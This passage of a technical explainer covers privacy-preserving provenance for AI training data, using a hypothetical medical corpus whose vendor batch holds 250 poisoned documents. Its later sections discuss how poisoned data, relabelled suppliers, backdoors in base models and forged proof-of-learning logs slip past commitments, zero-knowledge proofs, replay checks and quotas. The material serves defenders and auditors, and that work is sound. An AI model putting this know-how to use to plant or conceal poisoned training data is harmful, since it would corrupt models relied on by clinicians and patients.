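In 2014, Cheney and Perera judged such methods immature, with few formal guarantees about what they hide or disclose. Some later work gives firmer definitions for narrower problems. *On Optimizing the Trade-off between Privacy and Utility in Data Provenance* (2021) deals with databases, where the provenance of a result can reveal the query that produced it. Its method hides the query by giving different source records the same label, and is designed to lose as little information as possible. Finding the best solution is NP-hard, meaning nobody knows a fast method that always succeeds, but the paper reports that approximate methods work well in practice. The owner has to supply a hierarchy of more general labels, and the method doesn't yet cover graphs of processing steps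 like the one for the medical corpus.

### Counting the possible outputs

A view that follows all the rules can still let readers work out a secret, so the company needs to measure how much it gives away. *Provenance Views for Module Privacy* (Davidson, Khanna and colleagues, 2010) proposed a measure called Γ-privacy (gamma-privacy) for secret processing steps, such as the contractor's labelling method. The owner hides some of the step's inputs or outputs in the records of all its runs. The step is Γ-private if, for each input, the visible values are consistent with at least Γ different outputs. According to the paper, even a reader with unlimited computing power and the records of every possible run couldn't guess the output with a probability above 1/Γ.

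Suppose the contractor's method gives each document two yes/no labels, "reliable" and "contains doses". If the view shows both labels, only one output fits each document, so Γ is 1 and the reader knows the output. If it hides one label, two outputs fit, so Γ is 2 and the reader has a 50% chance of guessing correctly. If it hides both, four outputs fit, so Γ is 4 and the chance falls to 25%.

Hiding the inputs can be less effective than hiding the outputs. In the paper's example, a step computes three yes/no outputs from two yes/no inputs. Hiding any two of the outputs gives a Γ of 4, but hiding both inputs gives only 3. The step produces only three combinations of outputs, and readers can see all of them, so they know the correct one is among the three.

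The limit of 1/Γ holds only if readers know nothing else about the step. If they know that 90% of medical documents are labelled "reliable", they can guess a medical document's hidden label correctly 90% of the time, even though a Γ of 2 should limit them to 50%.

A large Γ can also provide little privacy if the possible outputs are nearly identical. Cheney and Perera give the example of a 1,024 × 1,024-pixel greyscale image with 256 shades. Changing one pixel can produce about 267 million different images, and nobody could tell most of them from the original. A view could therefore have a Γ of 267 million while revealing everything that matters about the picture. Similarly, a thousand possible versions of a labelling instruction hide very little if they differ only in punctuation.

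Davidson and colleagues proved that if every step in a procedure is secret, protecting each one separately protects them all. This no longer holds once some steps are public, because a reader who knows how a public step works can sometimes calculate a hidden input from its visible output. The company could disguise the public step by renaming it. *A Propagation Model for Provenance Views of Public/Private Workflows* (2012), a follow-up by Davidson, Milo and Roy, describes software that instead continues hiding values through the public steps, which protects the secret but leaves the buyer with less to check.

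The follow-up acknowledges that Γ-privacy has shortcomings and that stronger definitions are hard to apply. The best-known alternative is differential privacy, which adds random noise so that no single record has much effect on the published result. But people use provenance to repeat work and find errors, and a randomly altered parameter or document count would be useless for either.

Γ-privacy also protects only what a step does. The view still shows every connection between steps, so the graph could reveal the hospital's contribution even if the labelling method had a very large Γ.

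### Estimating whether someone will guess a hidden link

Blaustein and colleagues proposed a measure called opacity for hidden links. It runs from 0 to 1, and a higher value means an attacker is less likely to infer the link. A link shown in the view has an opacity of 0. If the view leaves out the node at either end and puts nothing in its place, the opacity is 1. Otherwise, the formula combines estimates of how likely the attacker is to focus on one of the two nodes and how likely they then are to guess this link rather than another.

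The running example is a social network in which c and g know each other through f, a node that represents gang involvement. The owner can protect the link between f and g in several ways. "Connections kept" is the average share of each node's connections that remains in the view.

| View | Connections kept | Opacity of the link |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-in for f with its links visible | 38% | 0 |
| No node for f; direct link from c to g | 27% | 1 |
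| Stand-in for f with no links | 13% | 0.882 |
| Stand-in for f with no links; direct link from c to g | 27% | 0.948 |

In the last two rows, adding a direct link improved both scores. The attacker in this model finds isolated nodes suspicious, and the link makes c and g look less isolated.

These figures depend entirely on the assumed attacker. Blaustein and colleagues assumed an 80% chance that the attacker would focus on a node with at most one connection and a 20% chance for any other node, and they used the same probabilities for guessing the other end of the link. They chose these as sample values and did not measure any real attacker's behaviour. They also left out anything the attacker knows about the subject, because it is hard to model.

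Most of the risk to the hospital comes from what a reader already knows about the subject. If the company deleted the hospital's node, the link from the corpus to the hospital would have an opacity of 1, the highest score, but the buyer could still tell from the document totals that a source was missing. The company can use opacity to compare two views of the same graph under the same assumptions, but not as the probability that the secret is safe.

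### What merging does to the search for poison

The company may not want the buyer to know how many batches it bought from the vendor or when they arrived. It could merge the 30 vendor batches, with their imports and stored copies, into one node called "commercial vendor", and show that node as the origin of all 15,000 documents. This view passes both tests for dependencies, because all of those documents did come from the vendor and nothing in it suggests a false origin.

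But the merge makes the poison in batch 17 much harder to remove, because the 250 poisoned documents were 50% of their batch and now make up only 1.7% of everything from the vendor.

| Origin the buyer sees | Documents with that origin | Poisoned share | Good documents lost by discarding them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch 17 | 500 | 50% | 250 |
| Commercial vendor | 15,000 | 1.7% | 14,750 |
| Licensed sources (vendor and hospital) | 20,000 | 1.25% | 19,750 |
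| None given | 100,000 | 0.25% | 99,750 |

Here the company itself has caused the same dilution that an attacker achieves by relabelling documents. A provenance-based filter might well keep all the vendor's documents, including the poisoned ones, because discarding them would mean losing 14,750 good ones.

Merging also makes inspection by hand less useful. Suppose the buyer pays a pharmacist to read 600 vendor documents chosen at random. On average, 10 of them will be poisoned. If the buyer can see the batches, they will find that all 10 came from batch 17 and can remove the entire batch. If the batches are merged, the buyer knows only that the vendor supplied 10 bad documents, and the other 240 are somewhere among the 14,400 that nobody has read.

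The company still has its full records and could find the batch if the buyer reported the problem. But this works only if the company is still in business, answers promptly and is willing to admit that it sold poisoned data. The buyer must also notice the poison first, which is harder without the batches.

### Giving each batch a random label

The buyer doesn't need to know who supplied a batch to remove it. The company could replace each supplier and batch number with a random label, such as "source 7F3K", and keep a private list of what the labels mean. The labels have to be random because readers can guess the input to a plain hash. The 500 documents from batch 17, half of them poisoned, would still form one segment. This follows the cautious option described by Danger and colleagues, in which the owner anonymises each hidden node separately instead of merging them, so no false dependencies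 arise.

The labels should stay the same from one release of the corpus to the next. If the company discovered six months later that the batch labelled 7F3K was poisoned, it could tell buyers to remove it without saying where it came from. But if all buyers receive the same labels, two of them can compare labels and find out which batches they have both bought. The company can prevent this by giving each buyer different labels, although it then has to translate every warning into each buyer's labels.

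Replacing source names with labels doesn't hide how many documents each source supplied. Apart from the web crawl, the buyer would see 30 sources with 500 documents each and one with 5,000, and could guess that the large one was a different kind of source. The company could divide the hospital's delivery into ten labelled parts of 500, so that the 31 sources would appear as 40 of equal size. The buyer then couldn't pick out the hospital's documents by counting, though their text might still identify the hospital.

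This has a drawback too. If, say, a software fault made everything from the hospital slightly wrong, the harm from each part might be too small for a filter to detect, and the buyer would have no reason to test the ten parts together. Small segments are best for catching a bad batch, but catching a bad supplier may require large ones. If the company can reveal the grouping without revealing the name, it could give each document two labels, one for the batch and one for the supplier. The supplier label would show that one source had delivered 5,000 documents, so the company has to decide whether that number is itself a secret.

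### Marking what was removed

If the record for batch 17 contains no medical review, the buyer can't tell whether nobody reviewed the batch or a pharmacist did and the company removed the result. The buyer would treat the batch differently in each case, so the view should show when something has been removed.

C2PA's signed manifests can accompany datasets. A manifest consists of assertions, which are labelled statements about a file, such as the camera used or the edits made. Someone who uses the file as an ingredient in a new one may remove an assertion from the original manifest but may not change it. They can delete the assertion entirely, or keep its labelled container and overwrite the contents with a standard marker and zeros. In either case, the new file's manifest must list the removal in a field called `redacted_assertions`.

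The entry in that field includes the assertion's label, so readers can see what type of information was removed and decide whether the removal was acceptable. C2PA also strongly recommends recording the redaction as an action. Sample code in Docs.rs' *c2pa 0.83.0*, a software library's documentation, removes a metadata assertion and gives the presence of personal information as the reason. The company could follow an older suggestion in C2PA's guidance and keep a detailed manifest for itself while giving everyone else a redacted version.

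The rules don't allow anyone to redact two types of assertion: the list of actions, which readers need to understand the file's history, and the hashes that tie the manifest to the file. If an employee enters the hospital's name in the description of an import action, nobody may redact it later, so the name should go in a separate assertion from the start. Validation fails after a redaction if the software still uses either of the two older formats for listing ingredients.

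A redaction mark can reveal part of the redacted information. If the hospital's record is the only one with a redacted supplier, readers can use the mark to pick it out. So the company should also redact the supplier from the records of the 30 vendor batches, even though Vendor V never asked for anonymity.

Sometimes the owner wants to conceal that anything is missing. Danger and colleagues describe a health service in which patients can look up the provenance of their own records. They recommend replacing the hidden steps with a stand-in for a clinical trial, but deleting the steps by which a doctor reached a diagnosis. In the second case, a stand-in might lead patients to suspect that an automatic system had been involved and to raise ethical objections. Everything left in the view, including every dependency, would be true, but the patient would come away believing that the doctor had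 worked without such a system. A rule like C2PA's would forbid deleting the steps without leaving a mark.

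## Letting outsiders check records they cannot read

The signature on an import record covers the hospital's name, so when the company removes the name, the signature no longer matches and the record fails the standard check for tampering. The company could sign the shortened record, but the buyer of the corpus would have to trust the company that nothing else had changed. Several cryptographic methods avoid this problem, ranging from an extra hash that takes about a microsecond to proofs that take hours on a GPU server.

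### Committing to the hospital's name

Hasan and colleagues proposed signing a commitment in place of any value that might later turn out to be sensitive:

```
comm(s) = hash(s, r)
```

Signatures in a provenance chain can cover a commitment, computed from a sensitive value and a large random number, instead of the value itself. In one example, the University of Arizona tests a DNA sample and, if the result looks odd, sends it to a lab in England, which shouldn't know about the earlier tests in case they bias its own. Arizona removes the name of the unusual test and its random number before sending the provenance chain. The English lab can still verify every signature, because the signatures cover the commitment, and Arizona can restore the name when the chain comes back.

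For the hospital's delivery, the procedure would be as follows.

1. The import script generates a random number of 256 bits, or 32 bytes.
2. It hashes the hospital's name together with this number and puts the result in the supplier field.
3. The employee who imported the files signs the record. The company stores the name and the random number beside it.
4. The buyer gets the record without the name or the number, and the signature still matches.
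5. An auditor who may know the name gets both, hashes them and compares the result with the supplier field.

Someone could quickly reverse a plain hash by trying all 6,000 candidate hospitals, but with a commitment, they must also guess the random number. Even if that number had only 128 bits, trying every combination would take about 2 × 10⁴² hashes, or more than 10²⁸ years at a million hashes a second. With 256 bits, even unlimited computing power wouldn't identify the hospital, because more than half of the hospitals in the directory would have some random number that produced the right hash.

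The company also can't claim later that the files came from a different hospital, because it has no feasible way to find another name and random number with the same hash.

Every record needs its own random number. If the company reused one, anybody who learned it from a single opened record could test all 6,000 names against the other records. Fresh numbers also make two commitments to the same supplier look unrelated, so the buyer can't use them to group batches by supplier. The company can still allow grouping by giving each supplier a random label, such as 7F3K, and publishing a commitment to the supplier behind each label. It then can't reassign a label without being detected after somebody finds poison in a batch.

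This requires one hash per field and a little storage. The company must keep the random numbers, since nobody can confirm a name without them. The buyer learns only that the company fixed some value before signing. That value could name a hospital or a disreputable website, or it could be a meaningless string, so the buyer has to trust the company or an auditor who has seen it.

### Encrypting fields for chosen auditors

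An auditor can't open a commitment without the company's help. If the company instead encrypts the name for chosen auditors and leaves it in the record, they can read it at any time, even after the company has gone out of business.

The simplest method is to encrypt the sensitive fields separately for each auditor, but a field that describes every change to a document can be very long. Hasan and colleagues instead encrypt the fields once, with a random session key used only for that entry, and then encrypt just the short session key for each auditor. The company can use different session keys for different fields, so a billing auditor, for example, can see who did the work but not what they did.

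With many auditors, even the encrypted session keys become numerous, so Hasan and colleagues use a tree of keys to reduce the number needed. Suppose there are eight auditors, each at one leaf of a binary tree with 15 nodes. Every node has a public key and a private key. Each auditor holds the four private keys on the path from their leaf to the root.

- If all eight auditors may read an entry, the company encrypts the session key once, with the root's public key.
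- If one auditor may not, it needs three copies: one for the four auditors in the other half of the tree, one for the pair nearest to the excluded auditor's own pair, and one for that auditor's immediate neighbour.
- If only four may read it and they fill one half of the tree, a single copy is enough. If the four sit at alternate leaves, it takes four copies, which is no better than having no tree.

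Auditors with similar rights should therefore be placed next to each other. Hasan and colleagues give the number of copies as the logarithm of the number of excluded auditors, which can't be right in general because it gives zero when only one auditor is excluded.

If the hospital doesn't want any single auditor to be able to read its name, the company can split the session key so that several auditors must act together. Suppose the key is 7 and any two of three auditors should be able to recover it. The company picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line y = 7 + 3x. It gives the auditors the heights of the line at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16. Any two auditors can reconstruct the line and find the key at x = 0. One auditor alone learns nothing about the key, because a line through a single point can cross x = 0 at any height. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic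 that wraps around at a prime. Hasan and colleagues also describe a version that requires one auditor from each of several groups, so the hospital could insist that somebody from its own group take part.

Encryption is practical because the measured slowdown on typical workloads, including encryption, was at most 13%. Readers without a key can still verify the signatures, but must trust the auditors for everything about the contents. An auditor with only some of the keys can undo the recorded changes, starting from the latest, until they reach an entry they can't decrypt.

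Encryption carries a risk that commitments don't, because a commitment contains nothing to decrypt. With encryption, every copy of the record contains the hospital's name in encrypted form, so if an auditor's private key leaks in five years, anyone who kept a copy can read the name.

### Hiding who signed

A signature can reveal a name that the record's fields conceal. Hasan and colleagues store the signer's identity in plaintext when they want every user to be able to check the chain. If the hospital signed its own delivery, anyone able to verify the signature would know the hospital's name. Sigstore's public log exposes signers' email addresses in the same way.

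Speranza, a design for software signing from 2023, hides the signer with a zero-knowledge proof, which demonstrates that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In the medical corpus, it would work like this:

1. The company privately records that the hospital may sign a certain delivery, and publishes a commitment to the hospital's identity.
2. The hospital logs in to a certificate authority, which issues a certificate containing a second commitment to the same identity, made with a different random number.
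3. The hospital signs the delivery and attaches a zero-knowledge proof that the two commitments contain the same identity.

Outsiders can then confirm that the authorised supplier signed, but they cannot tell who it is. Speranza's commitments are algebraic rather than plain hashes, so dividing one by the other cancels out the identity. The proof takes little computation because the hospital only has to show that it knows the difference between the two random numbers.

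The certificate authority and the company both still know the hospital's identity, and outsiders have to trust the authority to check logins properly. The log also shows when the hospital signed, which might help a journalist comparing dates.

### ZKPROV: proving that the data were approved

Customers of the medical model care more about what went into it than about who signed a delivery. In *ZKPROV*, Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday (2025) tried to prove that an answer came from a language model trained on approved data, while avoiding the heavy computation needed to prove each training step. In their system, an authority such as a hospital owns and approves the datasets, a provider trains the model, and a user asks it questions.

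1. The authority builds a tree of hashes over a dataset. It combines the root with an identifier and a list of topics, such as "cancer" and "age 65+", and signs the result, which serves as the dataset's metadata.
2. The provider checks the signature, fine-tunes an existing model on the dataset, and subtracts the old weights (the numbers that determine the model's behaviour) from the new ones.
3. It commits to the metadata, the signature, the old weights and the differences.
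4. It computes a fingerprint of the differences in each layer of the model and commits to that too.
5. For each question, it sends the user an answer and a proof.

The provider computes the fingerprint by multiplying each difference by a pseudorandom number and adding up the results. If the differences were 2, −1 and 3 and the pseudorandom numbers were 5, 4 and 1, the fingerprint would be 10 − 4 + 3 = 9. A different set of changes would almost certainly give a different total, as long as nobody can choose the changes to fit the pseudorandom numbers. Those numbers come from a seed that depends on the random values in the provider's commitments to the metadata and signature.

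The proof covers four statements:

- The authority's signature is valid for the committed metadata.
- The provider computed the fingerprints correctly.
- The committed differences equal the new weights minus the old ones.
- A hash links the committed metadata to this question and this answer, so nobody can reuse the proof for another conversation.

None of these statements is about training. The provider could hold a dataset that the hospital has properly signed, but fine-tune the model on poisoned documents instead. It could still subtract the weights, derive the pseudorandom numbers from the genuine metadata and compute correct fingerprints, so all four statements would be true. The statements also don't establish that the model wrote the answer, or that the dataset was relevant to the question.

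Namazi and colleagues claim more than this. They describe a statistical guarantee that the model "could not have reached its state without exposure" to the claimed data. But their formal definition of a forgery covers only metadata that the authority never signed. They suggest combining ZKPROV with separate proofs of training and of the model's answers, which would cover much of what the definition leaves out but bring back the heavy computation they wanted to avoid.

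The researchers tested the system with Llama-3.1-8B, which they fine-tuned on 800 biomedical questions. On a MacBook Air, a proof for 32 layers took 1.45 seconds to produce and 1.06 seconds to check. These timings need independent confirmation because the paper gives the same three pairs of times for two different experiments. One used a single dataset with 8, 16 and 32 layers, and the other used 8 layers with one, two and three datasets. A comparison with other systems gives 122 seconds for producing a proof. The tests with several datasets also covered only 800,000 parameters for each dataset, about 0.01% of the model's 8 billion.

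Users of ZKPROV have to trust the authority to approve only genuine datasets, since the security analysis assumes that it does. They must also trust the provider to have trained on the approved data, which is what they wanted to check. The proof hides the documents and the weights, but Namazi and colleagues acknowledge that the system has no formal protection against someone learning about the data by asking the model many questions.

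### Proving every step of fine-tuning

A stronger proof has to cover the training computation itself. *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training*, from Delft University of Technology, reports tests of such proofs for a very simple model trained on records of credit card customers. In the largest test, with 256 customers per training step and 23 facts about each, proving one step took about 3 seconds and produced about 80 kilobytes of proof. Proving in zero knowledge that a training example belonged to the committed dataset added 4.5 milliseconds and 20 kilobytes, regardless of the dataset's size. At that rate, membership proofs for the medical corpus's 100,000 documents would take 7.5 minutes and fill 2 gigabytes.

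The Delft work also found and fixed a flaw in a linear regression verifier, which had not checked that the model's errors were consistent with the labels. Outsiders who rely on a zero-knowledge proof are therefore also trusting that whoever wrote the checking software included every necessary condition.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that proves the fine-tuning of a language model step by step. To make this practical, the system uses LoRA, a common method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains two small matrices beside each large one. A 4,096 by 4,096 layer has about 16.8 million weights, while the two small matrices at rank 8 have 65,536 in total, 256 times fewer.

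Before training, the company would publish three hashes:

- The hash of the existing model that it is about to fine-tune.
- The root of a Merkle tree over the training examples. Each leaf covers the text, its source, its licence and a hash of the code that cleaned it.
- The hash of a manifest, which lists the training settings, the rules for choosing examples, and any quotas, such as a limit on the number of medical examples.

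At each training step, the software picks a batch of examples and proves that all of them belong to the committed dataset. It can pick them with a public random seed, so that outsiders can work out which leaves it used, or keep the selection hidden and prove membership in zero knowledge. It also proves that it computed the model's error, the corrections to the weights and the new weights according to the manifest. The output of each step is the input of the next, so nobody can skip a step. Finally, the software merges the proofs for all steps into one.

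The final statement is that training the published model with the published settings, on only committed examples, would produce the released model, within a stated margin for rounding. The proof needs this margin because it uses whole numbers in place of a GPU's usual decimals and approximates some functions with tables. The examples and intermediate calculations stay hidden.

Akgül and colleagues report these results for examples of up to 2,048 tokens, on a server with four GPUs:

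| | Rank 8 | Rank 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Time to prove one step | 16.8 seconds | 31.2 seconds |
| Peak memory | 23.6 GB | 37.9 GB |
| Rise in perplexity compared with unproved training | 2.2% | 2.9% |
| Time to check the final proof on a laptop | 181 ms | 183 ms |

The final proof was about 4 megabytes. Doubling the length of the examples raised the proving time to 40 seconds per step at rank 8. Hiding the choice of examples added only about 6%. When the team secretly changed the learning rate or another setting, the proof failed. An adversary trying to work out from the proofs which examples were in a hidden batch did no better than chance.

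With batches of 64, one pass through the medical corpus would take 1,563 steps. Proving them one after another would take about 7 hours at rank 8 or 13.5 hours at rank 16, if every document fitted into 2,048 tokens. A company could spend that long on proofs for a medical model.

But the paper doesn't name the model it fine-tuned or give its size, which makes the figures hard to interpret. The reported epoch (one pass through the data) has 10,000 steps, but the larger training mixture, with 200,000 examples in batches of 64, would need only about 3,100. Proving a step of language model training also reportedly took less than six times as long as proving a step of regression on 23 facts, which is surprising. Different hardware and proof methods could explain some of this, but someone else should reproduce the results before a regulator relies on them.

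Even if the system works as described, customers have to trust some things that it doesn't prove. The proof starts from the existing model, so a backdoor already in that model would survive unnoticed. Each leaf contains a hash of the cleaning code, but the proof doesn't show that anybody ran that code on the document. Customers who can reach the model only over the internet can't hash its weights, so they can't tell whether it is the model in the proof.

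### Replaying parts of the training run

A trainer willing to show a checker some of the data can use proof-of-learning, a method first proposed in 2021 that takes less computation. The trainer saves copies of the model at intervals and records the data used between copies. The checker picks a few intervals, repeats the training and compares the results. This hides little, because the checker needs the actual data and model to repeat the training.

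GPUs don't always give the same result twice, so the checker has to accept small differences. Researchers later found that an attacker can exploit this tolerance to make a false log that passes the check, using less computation than honest training. Akgül and colleagues also point out that trainers can choose which saved copies to present. A proof-of-learning log is therefore useful for catching honest mistakes, but gives weak protection against a company that wants to deceive.

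Statistical tests on the finished model don't require a full log. One kind relies on the fact that a language model briefly fits a piece of text better just after training on it, so a checker can estimate which texts it was trained on and in what order. Liu and Sharma argue in *Training Witnesses* (2026) that such tests are poor at detecting extra data. A model that shows all the expected signs of training on the declared documents may also have been trained on 250 poisoned ones.

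Liu and Sharma's method records every update on a signed tape but replays only some of them. Each record contains hashes of the batch of data and of the optimiser's state, the running information that training software keeps between steps. It also contains fingerprints of the model's weights before and after the update. The software makes each fingerprint by multiplying each weight matrix by a fixed, smaller matrix and hashing the result. Liu and Sharma prove that a cheating trainer has to alter either the fingerprint or a large number of weights, which a replay should reveal. They also make replays exact, which removes the tolerance that forgers of proof-of-learning logs exploit.

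The share of updates that the software replays strongly affects its chance of catching undeclared data. Suppose it replays 2% of updates, chosen at random, and always notices undeclared data in those it replays. If an attacker puts one poisoned document into each of 250 updates, the chance of catching at least one is over 99%. If the attacker packs all 250 documents into four updates of 64, the chance falls to about 8%. These figures are simplified, but they suggest that a company that trains its model in few updates should replay a larger share of them.

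Liu and Sharma tested the method on language models with between 100 million and 2 billion parameters. For a model with 2.02 billion parameters, the method made training take at most 1.19 times as long and use at most 1.11 times as much memory. These figures are for training a whole model, not only small LoRA matrices, so the method adds far less overhead than a zero-knowledge proof.

The saving comes from trusting an attestor, a disguised program on the trainer's own machine that measures the rest of the system and signs the tape. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer may control the training script, data, memory and disks, but can't copy, imitate or alter the attestor. They describe this as an engineering compromise and mention a stronger alternative that would prove the attestor's behaviour cryptographically. A trainer who reverse-engineered the attestor could presumably sign any tape.

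The checks available to outsiders depend on what the trainer publishes. If it publishes both the data and the model, they can check whether a particular text was in the training data. If it publishes only the model, they can still check that the trainer did not use undeclared data, such as test questions. The method does not certify either result for a model behind an online service.

Letting outsiders ask whether a particular text is in the corpus conflicts with the hospital's need for privacy. A customer who knows the wording of a poisoned document may want to check whether the company used it. But someone could also use such questions to test guesses about patients, for example by asking whether a particular version of the hospital's standard test letter is in the corpus. The company should let only auditors ask such questions, or leave documents with predictable wording out of the searchable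 part of the tape.

### Training inside protected hardware

Some processors can run a program in an enclave, an area of memory that even the machine's owner should not be able to read. The chip signs an attestation that includes a hash of the program. The company could train the medical model this way on a cloud provider's machines, and outsiders could confirm which training program ran without seeing the documents.

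Akgül and colleagues tested a limited version, in which the enclave held only the software that selects examples and prepares the proof. Training took 3% to 6% longer. The gradients and other intermediate values stayed outside the enclave, so the test didn't measure the slowdown from running all of the training inside one.

They argue that hardware alone can't settle a dispute over which data a company used. This is true if the attestation covers only the code. But an approved program could also hash every document it loads and include the Merkle root in its signed output, which would link the run to a particular corpus. Outsiders would then have to trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever reviewed the program. Namazi and colleagues object that enclaves are vulnerable to side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from clues such as timing or memory use. An attacker who extracted the signing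 key this way could forge attestations.

### Poison in the approved set

All of these methods are weakest against data that was poisoned from the start. Suppose Vendor V delivers batch 17 with 250 poisoned documents, the company records the delivery accurately, and an authority approves the corpus. The commitments will open to the right names. A zero-knowledge proof will confirm that the company trained on the committed documents, including the poisoned ones, and the attestor's tape will list the poisoned documents as declared data.

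The results are the same if an employee enters "web crawl" as the supplier when the batch arrives. Akgül and colleagues claim that attempts to include examples the policy forbids "fail at the membership/quota checks". That holds only if each example is tagged correctly. If the policy excluded Vendor V, the relabelled batch would still pass the checks, because the committed leaves record the web as its source.

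| Method | Poison added after the company committed to the data | Poison in the committed data | False supplier entered on arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment to the supplier's name | Missed, unless the record also has a hash of the data | Missed | Missed |
| ZKPROV | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| Training Witnesses | Caught if the software replays an affected step | Missed, unless the checker already knows the text | Missed |
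| Enclave | Caught if the program compares the data with the committed root | Missed | Missed |

Quotas don't help much either. Akgül and colleagues simulate a rule that limits medical examples to 5% of an epoch, and a company could set a similar limit for each supplier. But Souly and colleagues found that a few hundred poisoned documents can be enough to compromise a model, whatever their share of the data, and 250 would fit within almost any limit a company would choose.

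A company could also prove that every hidden document had passed a particular filter. The proof would not rule out poison that the filter misses, which might well include poison like that of Draganov and colleagues.

Hiding the data can make poisoned documents harder to find, because fewer people can read them. A customer who has only a 4-megabyte proof cannot compare batches, run new filters as they appear or hire a pharmacist to read the documents, as a buyer with the full corpus could. The customer has to rely on how carefully the authority checked the documents before approving them.

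Commitments can make that inspection more trustworthy. Suppose the company publishes the Merkle root of the corpus before an auditor chooses 1,000 documents at random. The company then has to hand over those documents with a proof that each belongs under the root, so it can't substitute cleaner ones. If 250 of the 100,000 documents are poisoned, the auditor has a 92% chance of drawing at least one. Drawing about 1,840 documents would raise that to 99% and still leave more than 98% of the corpus unread. The auditor would still have to recognise the wrong dose in a poisoned document.

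## Deciding what to record and who may see it

Redaction, commitments and proofs let a company hide parts of a record, but the company still has to decide which fields to record and which to hide. If it accepts whatever its software records by default, it will probably keep and share too much. It is better to choose fields based on the decisions that readers have to make, because a field that supports no decision only adds risk.

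### A procedure in four steps

1. List the decisions each reader has to make.
2. Find the least detail that supports each decision.
3. Choose a protection for every field.
4. Attack the result, first as a forger and then as a snooper.

*Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) lists what different staff need to know about data, which is a starting point for deciding what to record. Data scientists and engineers need to check usage rights, freshness and privacy before they build on data. Product managers want to know how the data came about and what restrictions apply. Procurement and legal staff judge whether the data is lawful, good enough and not redundant. The list leaves out security, so a company should make sure its records also support at least two other decisions: which data to remove when a source turns out to be bad, and which records to stop trusting when somebody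 steals a key.

The second step often shows that readers need less information than they ask for. If a reader would do the same thing for two values of a field, that reader doesn't need to tell them apart. For instance, the training team can remove a bad batch without knowing who sent it.

A company should record somewhat more than it shows, because nobody can foresee every question an investigator will ask, and the company may be unable to reconstruct a field it never captured. For example, the address of the vendor's server does not affect everyday decisions, but an investigator would trust it more than a label the vendor typed.

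In the third step, each field gets one of four protections for each reader:

- **Plain**, if the reader must know the value.
- **Pseudonym**, meaning a random label, if the reader only needs to see which records share a value.
- **Commitment**, if the reader only needs assurance that nobody can change the value later.
- **Absent**, if the reader needs none of these.

Anyone who checks a record's signature needs at least a commitment for every hidden field that the signature covers. The "absent" option therefore works only for readers who don't check signatures, or for fields outside the signed record. The company can list the pseudonyms in a separate signed statement, next to the corresponding commitments.

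### The medical corpus, field by field

The customer in this table is the developer who buys the corpus. A clinic that buys only the model gets the public information and a signed certification. The rows are the fields of record 0017, plus the number of documents. The same rules apply to every licensed delivery, whether from the vendor or the hospital, because a special rule for the hospital would single it out. In the public column, "plain" means the company publishes a rough value for the whole corpus, never one for each delivery.

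| Field | Training team | Customer | Auditor | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record number | Plain | Pseudonym | Plain | Absent |
| Activity | Plain | Plain | Plain | Plain |
| Supplier | Pseudonym | Commitment | Plain | Absent |
| Source address | Commitment | Commitment | Plain | Absent |
| Time | Plain | Commitment | Plain | Plain |
| User | Plain | Commitment | Plain | Absent |
| Host | Commitment | Commitment | Plain | Absent |
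| Software version | Plain | Commitment | Plain | Absent |
| Parameters | Plain | Plain | Plain | Plain |
| Number of documents | Plain | Plain | Plain | Plain |
| Hash as received | Plain | Commitment | Plain | Absent |
| Hash as stored | Plain | Plain | Plain | Commitment |
| Storage location | Plain | Absent | Absent | Absent |

If the training team sees only a label for each supplier, it can still test or remove everything from one supplier, and far fewer people can leak the hospital's name. The team may object that an experienced engineer might have recognised a disreputable name. But the staff who sign contracts know the names anyway, so they can vet each supplier before it gets a label.

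Customers get even less information and don't see supplier labels, because a label would show them that one source delivered 5,000 documents. The import script should therefore split the hospital's delivery into ten records of 500 documents when it first records the data, since nobody can split a signed record later. Customers then depend on the training team, which can see the supplier labels, to find a fault that affects all ten records.

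The hospital might not want the auditor to know its name either. But an outsider cannot compare the records with contracts and invoices without knowing who the suppliers are. The company could let the hospital approve the auditor, or encrypt the name so that two auditors must act together to read it.

Customers who can't see the import time can't check whether a signing key was still valid when it was used, so the auditor has to check for them. Customers might also want dates to avoid outdated drug advice, but the document's own date is more useful for that than the import date.

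Cleaning parameters are the field a competitor would most like to read. Customers still receive them in readable form because they need to know whether patients' names were removed. This is safe for the hospital only if the company runs the same cleaning steps on every licensed delivery. The public gets one sentence about removing duplicates and names.

Customers need the stored hash to check the documents they receive. For the public, the company publishes a Merkle root as a commitment to the same documents. The signed record leaves out the storage location because the location changes whenever the company moves its files, and only the training team uses it. A lookup table that the company can edit is enough for that.

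### Attacking the result

A member of the company's staff should try each way of falsifying a record on a test copy. Signatures and published roots should expose most of the forgeries, but not a false supplier entered when the data is captured. That forgery is even harder to catch under this table, because the training team can no longer compare its records with the vendor's invoices. An auditor who visits every three months might find the mismatch only after several training runs. The staff who pay the invoices already know the suppliers, so they should check the records against the invoices before each run.

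The snooper gets the customer's view, all public information and a directory of 6,000 hospitals. Knowing the conversion software and the month of import would cut the list to about 15 hospitals, but the table hides both. If the company publishes only that it collected the data between January and June, and 1% of hospitals announce a data-sharing agreement in any given month, about 360 hospitals would fit. The documents may also contain clues that narrow the list, such as the name of a local clinic, and no rule about provenance fields can prevent that.

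This exercise also finds leaks that are easy to miss on paper:

- A pseudonym for the user looks harmless, but if one employee imports only the hospital's files, her pseudonym ties the ten parts together again. So does a personal signing key. Customers should therefore see one signature from the import script, with the employee's own signature reserved for the team and the auditor.
- A public log that gives the size of the corpus every day would show a jump of 5,000 documents when the hospital's files arrived. The log should contain a commitment to the size, which the auditor can open to check for documents that have reappeared.
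- Giving each buyer different batch labels is pointless if every buyer also gets the same document hashes, because two buyers can simply match those.

### What the US and its partners recommend

*AI Data Security* is non-binding guidance published in May 2025 by the NSA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* particularly encourages defence companies, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to adopt it.

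It recommends a provenance database with cryptographic signatures and an append-only ledger of changes, so that no single party can alter data undetected. Whenever somebody permanently changes an item, even by cropping a picture, the new version should go in as a new entry with the change documented. Before training, organisations should also check that their metadata is complete and consistent.

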